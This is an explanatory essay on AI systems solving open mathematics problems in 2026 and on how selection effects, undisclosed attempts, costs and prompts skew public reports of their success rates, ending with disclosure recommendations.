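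In his paper with Tom Adamczewski, Bloom similarly writes that many of the Erdős problems AI solved early on were obscure, that mathematicians had forgotten them until his website made them popular, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He had previously criticised the use of his site as a benchmark, partly because people had put very different amounts of effort into the problems.

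Neglected problems are not always easy, though. In *LLMs and Napkin Problems*, Pradipta Mitra (2026) reports that he tried GPT-5.5 on two open problems from his own old papers on network algorithms. He had been hopeful after OpenAI's success with the unit distance problem, but the model solved neither. Two failures are weak evidence, but they are what one would expect, because neglected problems can have any level of difficulty, while most of the easy problems that many people have tried have already been solved.

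Problem 1196, which Price solved with ChatGPT in April 2026, lies somewhere between the two. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Serious mathematicians who specialized in the area had tried and failed to solve it, but they had apparently all begun by restating it in terms of probability. The model solved it without doing so. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Daniel Litt calls the result "reasonably interesting", unlike the earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems.

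### Problems that people had tried hard to solve

AI's best-known successes were not on neglected problems. Adamczewski and Bloom single out three Erdős problems, numbers 90, 146 and 183, as famous in their fields and the subject of many papers and partial results. They call the solutions a watershed for AI in mathematics.

Problem 90 is the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*, and OpenAI's model found arrangements with more such pairs than he conjectured. The mathematician Timothy Gowers described the problem as one of Erdős's favourite questions and said that many mathematicians had tried it. A reader's comment on Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* quotes him and adds that they may have failed because most of them believed the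 conjecture and so weren't looking for a counterexample. The model's construction used algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before.

Problem 183 is about colouring every link between pairs of points in a set with one of *k* colours. With enough points, there must be a triangle whose sides are all the same colour, and the problem is to find how fast the number of points needed grows with *k*. An OpenAI model proved that it grows faster than exponentially. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, writes that he hadn't necessarily expected to see this solved in his lifetime. He had once worked on it, in the direction that turned out to be right. Problem 146, posed by Erdős and Miklós Simonovits, is about how many links a network can have if it avoids certain patterns.

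Bloom put problem 1 on his list for FrontierMath Erdős, so we know who chose this problem and that he chose it before GPT-6 Astra solved it. No two different selections from the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on have the same sum, and the largest of the first *n* is half of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of any set of *n* whole numbers with this property always exceeds some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. In the 1960s, John Conway and Richard Guy found sets whose largest member is less than a quarter of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. The model disproved the conjecture by showing that this fraction can be as small as one likes.

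In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The proof also settles two other central questions, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. Mathematicians had worked on the Kakeya conjecture for decades and settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

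The Riemann hypothesis had probably received the most attention of all these problems. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. People had solved only one of the seven before 2026 (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, chose to pursue the hypothesis with Claude, and the company had already given Claude the problem in August.

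Even a much weaker result than the Riemann hypothesis had seemed out of reach. Before October 2026, mathematicians could rule out zeros of the zeta function only in a region that keeps narrowing, not in a strip of fixed width. OpenAI's model then proved that no zero has real part above 7/8. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says he had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction". Leech and colleagues quote Frank Calegari as saying that no one had imagined a proof of it that didn't also prove the full hypothesis.

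In all these cases, people largely chose which problem to work on. Erdős's problems were already on a public list that AI companies had begun to treat as a benchmark, and the other two were famous. There is no sign that a model picked any of them from a larger pool. These cases are therefore strong evidence that models can solve hard problems, but not that they can find the open problems they are able to solve.

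### Difficulty in hindsight

A proof can make a problem look easier than it was. Gowers describes a common reaction to the AI solutions, in which experts are amazed at first, then look more closely and decide that the approach was not very novel and that a suitable specialist could have found it quite easily with the right small hint. But nobody had that hint, and if many specialists looked for the argument and missed it, the problem was hard for them.

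Known techniques can also solve hard problems. The paper on the 7/8 result describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, recognised a trick of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of systems that evolve over time. Using it still required seeing that it would work on these problems, and Sauer called the solutions deeply creative.

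Sometimes the model avoided a step that had stopped everyone else. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is the question of whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. To extend that proof to fractions, they looked for a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but no one could find one. Leech and colleagues report that the OpenAI model's 62-page proof doesn't need such a formula, though it relies on two other new results from the same release. So a problem can be very hard for people who share an approach but easier for a solver that tries a different one.

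People can judge a problem's difficulty more fairly before it is solved, because no known proof can influence them. For its Open Problems collection, Epoch AI asked contributors to estimate how many mathematicians had made serious attempts on each problem, and the answers ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. Contributors also guessed how long the person best suited to a problem would have to work on it full time to have an even chance of solving it. Their guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. These are rough opinions, but both measure difficulty more directly than a problem's age does.

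### Thirty-two of the hundred most discussed

A few famous successes could be lucky exceptions, especially if they are hand-picked. To avoid this selection bias, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Within six months, AI systems and mathematicians, many of whom used AI heavily, had resolved 32. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

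The ranking limits cherry-picking because a problem's place on the list doesn't depend on whether AI solved it. Mathematicians wrote most of the papers long before any model could attempt the problems, and the list includes the 68 problems that remain unresolved. A problem that hundreds of papers mention has probably not been neglected. Mathematicians used to settle fewer than one of these problems a year, so it is hard to argue that the 32 were easy questions that nobody had tried to solve.

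Mentions still measure how much a problem is discussed rather than how hard it is. A problem in a large field gets more mentions than an equally hard one in a small field, and mentions of a question without a standard name are difficult to count. If the count includes papers written after a problem was solved, the solution itself could raise the problem's rank. Some of the 32 may also depend on each other. The proof of local smoothing also settles restriction and Kakeya, so a single advance could account for three entries.

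Like the 17 solutions on Bloom's list, the 32 came from many solvers who made an unknown number of attempts, so we can't calculate a success rate from them. Companies have good reason to work on famous problems, so the top 100 probably received far more computing power than 100 obscure problems would.

A different ranking gives a lower figure. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, using a statistical model to combine language models' judgments of pairs of problems. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the 500 problems (18%) among the results that OpenAI released in October. This ranking can include important problems that few papers name, but it depends on the taste of language models, which ProofAtlas says is no substitute for expert consensus. The two percentages cover different periods and solvers, so the gap between them is weak evidence of which list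 is harder.

### Do models mainly find counterexamples?

In August 2026, AI seemed particularly good at refuting conjectures. Gowers observed that models had used counterexamples to settle almost all of the most famous problems they had solved. These included the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, and two of the ten problems that OpenAI announced on 1 August. One of the two was the triangle-colouring problem. The other was whether every group, in the algebraic sense, is sofic, which means roughly that permutations of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. OpenAI's model constructed a group that is not sofic.

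Gowers then tried to say exactly what a counterexample is, and found it surprisingly difficult. For example, Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is a number *N* beyond which every odd number is a sum of three primes. Logically, *N* is a counterexample to the claim that beyond every number there is an odd number that is not a sum of three primes. But nobody would describe the theorem that way, because the hard part was finding the three primes, not *N*.

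Mathematicians tend to call an object a counterexample if it refutes something they had good reason to believe, and an example otherwise. Few experts were confident that all groups are sofic, so Gowers thinks of the new group as the first example of a non-sofic group. People who had expected exponential growth saw the triangle-colouring result as a counterexample, but Gowers saw it as only an example.

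Proving almost anything also involves searching for an object with the right properties. A proof by induction, for example, may require finding a stronger statement that makes the induction work. GPT-6 Astra found such a statement when it proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture. A model that was good at finding such objects would therefore have an advantage with proofs as well as counterexamples.

Gowers suggested that the real strengths of language models are that they know a great deal of mathematics and can keep trying after many failed attempts. These strengths would suit problems best solved by trying many ideas, not necessarily new ones, until one works. He thought people were still better at studying a problem more deeply until they found a new concept. Looking for a counterexample by trying one standard example after another fits the models' strengths well, but other ways of finding counterexamples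 don't, so he left open whether his suggestion explains the pattern.

Since then, the pattern has mostly disappeared. Among the 300 most discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against the idea that AI mainly finds counterexamples. It doesn't show that AI is worse than people at finding them, because with so few problems the gap could easily be chance. The proofs of local smoothing and the Riemann hypothesis also came after Gowers's post, which described only a few months of results.

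Leech and colleagues put the share at 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 found about 50, or 13%, in a rough search of the summaries for words such as "disproof" and "counterexample" (*翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题*, 2026). Both figures are far below OpenConjecture's 56%, so the share probably depends more on the problems than on the solver.

### Using up the problems

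In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published on 11 September 2026, Tao (2026) and 24 other Fields medalists acknowledge that language models can solve major problems in many fields, but warn that AI companies harm mathematics by using those problems as benchmarks. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to another Millennium problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the argument that followed over how to divide the credit between people and machines.

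Part of the concern is that good open problems are in limited supply. Mathematicians use them to train students and test new methods, and have often built theories while failing to solve one. A long machine-written proof may solve the problem without producing the theory. Mathematicians may also stop trying to solve open problems themselves. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he no longer works on them because "there is no point anymore".

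Willems reports in *Erdős problems in the AI era* that the share of resolved problems in Bloom's database has risen from 35.5% to 47.2% since the first snapshot. Bloom had partly hoped for this when he set up the site, wanting modern techniques to clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones. He may not have expected AI to start on the core so quickly. By the end of October, 17 of the 68 conjectures he chose for their difficulty had been solved.

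Solutions can also make new problems accessible. Within days of the unit distance result, mathematicians used related techniques on other important questions. Four of them, including Bloom, disproved the real-number version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture, which says roughly that a set of numbers can't have both few different sums and few different products. The version for whole numbers is still open. Mathematicians also publish new conjectures every week, but it takes years of failed attempts to learn that a question is hard, so a new conjecture can't immediately replace a problem that specialists have worked on since 1946.

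Depletion also distorts later success rates. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 open problems, 100 are easy and 900 are hard. A model has a 50% chance of solving each easy problem and a 1% chance of solving each hard one. After the first run, the solved problems leave the pool, and either the same model or a better one tries the rest. The better model has a 60% chance on each easy problem and a 2% chance on each hard one.

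| Run | Easy problems | Hard problems | Expected solutions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 100 | 900 | 59 | 5.9% |
| Second run, same model | 50 | 891 | 34 | 3.6% |
| Second run, better model | 50 | 891 | 48 | 5.1% |

The same model appears to have become much worse. The better model also scores below the first run, although it is more likely to solve each problem. Anyone who compared only the success rates would conclude that progress had stopped. The same could happen with djbinder's list, since the 68 remaining problems may well be harder than the 32 that were solved.

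Testing every model on one fixed list avoids this distortion, but later models may learn published solutions in training, so a correct answer no longer shows that they could have found the solution themselves. Removing the solved problems from the list brings the distortion back.

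## How do selection effects bias public reports?

Success rates from a shrinking pool can make models look worse than they are. Announcements usually have the opposite effect, because people publicise the problems a model solved and rarely mention the ones it didn't. In his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao observed that most of the evidence about AI and research mathematics had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom list the four shortcomings he described:

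1. People announce successes but not failures, which is known as reporting bias.
2. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used.
3. Mathematicians may have guided the model with prompts that nobody has published.
4. Some or all of a solution may already have been in the literature, and so in the model's training data.

Fifth, Adamczewski and Bloom add that developers rarely test different models on the same problems, so outsiders can't tell which model is best or when models first became able to prove a given result.

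They fixed the problems and the budget in advance and let the model work alone, which deals with every shortcoming except the fourth. An open problem has no complete published solution for the model to copy. But a model may combine known results in a way that mathematicians would accept as original research, and experts can find it hard to judge how much of a solution is new.

### Ten solutions from how many problems?

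Suppose a company announces that its model has solved ten open problems, and that the computing for those ten solutions cost $2,000. This could be true whether the company tried 50 problems or 4,000. If every attempt costs $200, the possibilities look like this:

| Problems tried | Solved | Success rate | Total cost | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 20% | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 500 | 10 | 2% | $100,000 | $10,000 |
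| 4,000 | 10 | 0.25% | $800,000 | $80,000 |

The real gap is probably wider, because failures usually cost more than successes. A run ends when the model finds a proof, but otherwise it may continue until the money runs out.

A company can also try the same problem many times. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% in ten attempts and 64% in 50. A report that mentions only the successful attempt makes success look more likely than it was. However, an average success rate of 2% across problems can mean that the model always solves one problem in 50 and never solves the others. Fifty attempts at a randomly chosen problem would then be no more likely to succeed than one. GPT-6 Astra's repeated attempts at Bloom's conjectures fell between these two cases, so the effect of undisclosed retries depends on the problem.

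Those attempts also show how large the distortion can be. Someone who saw only the successes, and counted only the cheapest one for each problem, could truthfully report that GPT-6 Astra had settled five important Erdős problems for about $1,600, or $320 each. With the failures included, the cost was over $220,000, or $44,000 each, nearly 140 times as much.

Disclosing the number of problems tried doesn't remove the bias if unsuccessful groups don't publish. Suppose ten groups each try 50 problems, with a 2% chance of solving each one. On average, about six groups solve at least one problem and publish their results with the number they tried, while the other four publish nothing. The groups that publish average about 1.6 solved problems each, so their reports imply a success rate of about 3.1% instead of the true 2%.

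### From choosing a problem to withdrawing a proof

The bias begins with the choice of problems. Scientific American notes that technology companies may focus on questions that show off their models but matter little to mathematics. Trying many famous problems lowers the success rate because they tend to be hard, while choosing problems that suit a model's known strengths raises it.

People then decide how long to keep trying, and they tend to put more effort into problems where they are making progress. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an example. In September, after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones and a few other important problems. Nearly 100 agents soon settled a related question about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most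 promising problem and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started.

The agents produced about 300 billion tokens of output across all the problems, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Counting only Navier–Stokes, the successful problem, would understate the computing used by more than half. Shifting effort to it also makes the abandoned problems look harder than they may be, because the model had less chance to solve them. OpenAI disclosed both totals, so readers can allow for this.

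The choice of which outputs to check can bias public reports in either direction. If people check the most promising outputs first, as may have happened in the Banach space project, the share that pass will overstate the accuracy of the rest. But correct proofs that nobody checks don't count as successes, so the number of confirmed solutions may understate how many problems the models solved.

Announcements mostly make the success rate look higher than it is. Tao (2026) pointed out in January that people who make no progress with an AI tool have little incentive to report it, which is why he welcomed Ivanisvili and Seven's database of failed attempts. The unit distance result also came from a larger test, on what OpenAI called "a collection of Erdős problems" in an explanation quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. That description does not include how many problems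 the model failed to solve.

Tao added that when people do report failures, the news is less likely to go viral. This multiplies the bias from underreporting failures. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model solves 2 problems out of 100, and people report every success but only one failure in 20. The public record then contains 2 successes and about 5 failures, an apparent success rate of 29%. If each success also reaches ten times as many readers as each failure, about 80% of the results that people see will be successes.

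Corrections often attract less attention than the original claim. OpenAI's Kevin Weil deleted his October 2025 post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems, but not everyone who had read the post would have learned of the deletion. The number of withdrawn proofs is also a poor measure of the number of wrong ones, because a wrong proof is usually withdrawn only after somebody reads it closely enough to find the mistake.

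### What OpenAI disclosed

In February 2026, OpenAI published an attempt at each of the ten problems in the first batch of First Proof, including the attempts that failed. The company estimated in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five had a high chance of being correct. Readers therefore knew how many problems the model had tried, but not how many attempts it had made at each one.

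The model was still in training, and staff kept trying new versions. It solved problems 9 and 10 first, then problem 6, and problem 4 two days after that. For some problems, OpenAI published the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgement. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful, and asked it to clarify parts of some proofs after experts had commented. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* adds that the rules of First Proof didn't allow such human input.

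Picking the best of several attempts can greatly raise a model's apparent success rate. If a model produces a correct proof 30% of the time, four independent attempts will include at least one correct proof 76% of the time. If an expert can recognise the correct proof, the model will appear to solve the problem about three times out of four. This rate fairly measures what the model and an expert can do together, but not how far to trust the model's first answer. The expert can also choose wrongly. OpenAI initially believed its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, and later concluded that it was not.

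On 1 August, OpenAI published less about its failures. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents "a selection of ten results" by an internal version of Astra, with Lean proofs and the model's own account of how it reached each solution. It omits the number of problems the model tried. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed the omission and also wanted to see the prompts.

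The cost of the successes also caused confusion. OpenAI put the total cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison read this as just under $2,000 per problem, which is up to ten times as much. A Forbes story, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000*, reported that the cost of producing new results on ten old problems had fallen to $2,000. That is close to what OpenAI wrote, but a reader could easily conclude that anyone could expect to solve any ten old problems for $2,000.

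The figure also covers only the search for solutions, not writing the papers or the Lean proofs. OpenAI calculated it at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which are about half of GPT-6 Astra's. At Astra's prices, the same number of tokens would cost nearly $4,000.

The announcement also gave readers little basis for comparing models. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the AI blogger Zvi wrote that it was unclear how much better Astra was at mathematics than Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. To show the difference, OpenAI would have had to run those models on the same problems.

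### Success rates of 2%, 45% and 9%

Three success rates for OpenAI's models later circulated, and they measure different things. The lowest comes from a rumour on the mathematician Frank Calegari's blog that OpenAI had tried "something like 500 problems" to get its ten solutions in August. That would be a success rate of about 2% (theHigherGeometer, 2026). OpenAI has not confirmed the number of problems. If the rumour is right, and each failure cost as much as the average success, the computing for all the attempts cost about $100,000, or $10,000 per solution.

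Leech and colleagues attribute the highest rate, 45%, to an earlier OpenAI announcement, citing a social media post by Elliot Glazer. The figure probably comes from a chart that OpenAI published with its Navier–Stokes result. Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026) reports that the chart showed the newer internal model solving up to nearly 48% of a selected set of open problems, about three times Astra's best result. If the 45% does come from this chart, it applies to a selected set of problems and to a different model from the one that produced the ten solutions in August.

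The third rate is from October, when OpenAI reported progress on 9% of about 4,000 problems. The model was the newer one or a later version of it, so the drop from 45% doesn't mean the model had become worse.

If Astra's best result on the selected set was about a third of 48%, it solved roughly 16% of those problems, compared with the rumoured 2% in August. The newer model scored 48% on the selected set and 9% on the larger one. On these figures, both models did at least five times as well on the selected set, which suggests its problems were easier or the models had more computing time for each one. The comparison is rough, because it combines a rumour with a chart and the definitions of success may differ, but it suggests that the choice of problems affected these rates more than the choice of model did.

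### Four thousand problems, ten sets of prompts

OpenAI clearly improved on August by publishing the total of 4,000 problems, but its announcement of the October release doesn't explain how it chose them. Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians whose reactions Proofs and Prompts collected, complained that OpenAI had not shared basic information about how it selected problems or how often its attempts failed. His complaint about failures is only partly fair, since the total shows that the model made no reported progress on more than 90% of the problems. But the total doesn't show whether the model failed mostly on famous problems or on obscure ones.

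The rate also depends heavily on the problems the model failed to solve. If OpenAI had left 2,000 of these off its list, the same 372 results would have given a rate of 19%. Adding 4,000 problems the model couldn't solve would have lowered the rate to under 5%. Without knowing how OpenAI chose the problems, a mathematician can't use the 9% to estimate the model's chances on a new one.

According to Leech and colleagues, only ten of the results came with OpenAI's prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning, and the rest came with neither. Unless OpenAI picked those ten at random, they may not be typical. Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, which leaves less room for human guidance than a long conversation would, but one prompt can still contain a useful hint. Readers also can't tell from the number of prompts in a successful run whether other runs on the same problem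 failed.

| OpenAI's report | Problems tried | Attempts per problem | Computing | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, February | 10 | Several for some problems | Undisclosed | Examples of typical prompts |
| Ten advances, August | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | About $2,000 for the solutions | Undisclosed |
| Navier–Stokes, September | All open Millennium problems and a few others | Several groups of agents | About 300 billion output tokens in total | A description |
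| October release | About 4,000 | One prompt for most published results | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | Ten results only |

### What failed attempts can't undo

Mathematicians can reply that failed attempts don't undo the proof of a hard theorem. In fields that rely on statistics, by contrast, a success can be due to luck. If researchers run 20 trials of a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Reporting only the successful trials would make the drug look effective. A correct proof can't be a fluke in this way. If Lean accepts the proof and the formal statement is the right one, the theorem is true even if there were 499 failures on other problems.

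The reply is much weaker for proofs that nobody has checked. A model that makes thousands of attempts will also produce many flawed arguments, and people who select the most convincing ones may select some that are flawed. Readers then need to know the number of failures to judge whether the result is true, since a claim selected from 500 attempts deserves more suspicion than the same model's only attempt.

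A verified proof shows that a model can produce that kind of result under some conditions. Epoch AI calls results like the unit distance proof an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. Unreported failures don't weaken that conclusion, but it might be weaker if people helped the model in ways they didn't disclose.

Selection effects undermine claims about how often a model succeeds, what a solution costs, and whether someone else can rely on the model for their own problem. Xiaolei Wu, a contributor to Proofs and Prompts, had often tried ChatGPT without success on a well-known question about an infinite group called Thompson's group *F*. OpenAI's October release contained an answer. Wu guessed that he hadn't had the newest model or enough tokens. A reader who heard only about OpenAI's success would have expected Wu's attempts to go better.

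Wu's reaction also suggests a way to assess progress without knowing what the company tried. When he looked at the group theory results, he recognised almost all the major open problems in his field and noticed that one, the Whitehead conjecture, was missing. A specialist who already knows which problems matter can count how many have been solved. djbinder's count of the most discussed problems is similar. Such a count can show how much of a field AI has solved, but not how many attempts or how much money it took.

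### What mathematicians asked for

The fullest proposal for disclosure comes from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), based at the Institute for Advanced Study. According to TechSpot, OpenAI helped assemble the group, which is independent of the company. On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The group surveyed mathematicians about a case in which OpenAI had announced many results without details, and received more than 600 replies.

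AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 29 September. The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use. For companies that continue, it recommends publishing the following for each result:

- the name of the model and the prompts
- a summary of the model's chain of thought
- the time taken and the estimated cost of computing
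- an account of how AI came to be used on that problem

A company that releases many results at once should also explain how it chose the problems and report how many others of similar difficulty its models failed to solve. AGMAI further recommends a Lean proof where possible, a thorough search for earlier work, and a repository that no AI company controls and that records every later change.

A week later, OpenAI partly followed these recommendations. It refused to stop testing unreleased models. It published the number of problems attempted and the average compute used per result, but released prompts for only ten results. It put the papers in its own GitHub repository and said it was still exploring alternatives hosted by the mathematical community.

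The recommendations would also leave some selection effects in place. They cover failures on other problems, but don't explicitly cover how many runs failed on a problem before one succeeded. The company would decide which problems count as comparably difficult. And since the recommendations apply when a company releases results, a company that tried 1,000 problems and solved none could follow them without disclosing anything.

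An informative report would therefore go somewhat further. It would contain:

- the full list of problems, who chose them and why, with a date showing that the list existed before the run
- the number of attempts on each problem, the versions of the model used, and the rule for stopping
- the total cost, including failures, as well as the cost of the successful runs
- all prompts and hints, and the method for picking among several answers
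- the definition of success, who checked the answers, and how many remain unchecked
- any earlier solutions found, and a record of later corrections and withdrawals

Adamczewski and Bloom's report on their benchmark run contains most of this, so the standard is achievable at least for 68 problems. Publishing prompts and attempt counts for 4,000 would take more work, but much of it could be automated. A company that doesn't want competitors to see which problems it is about to try could publish a cryptographic hash of its list before the run and the list afterward. The hash is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the list.
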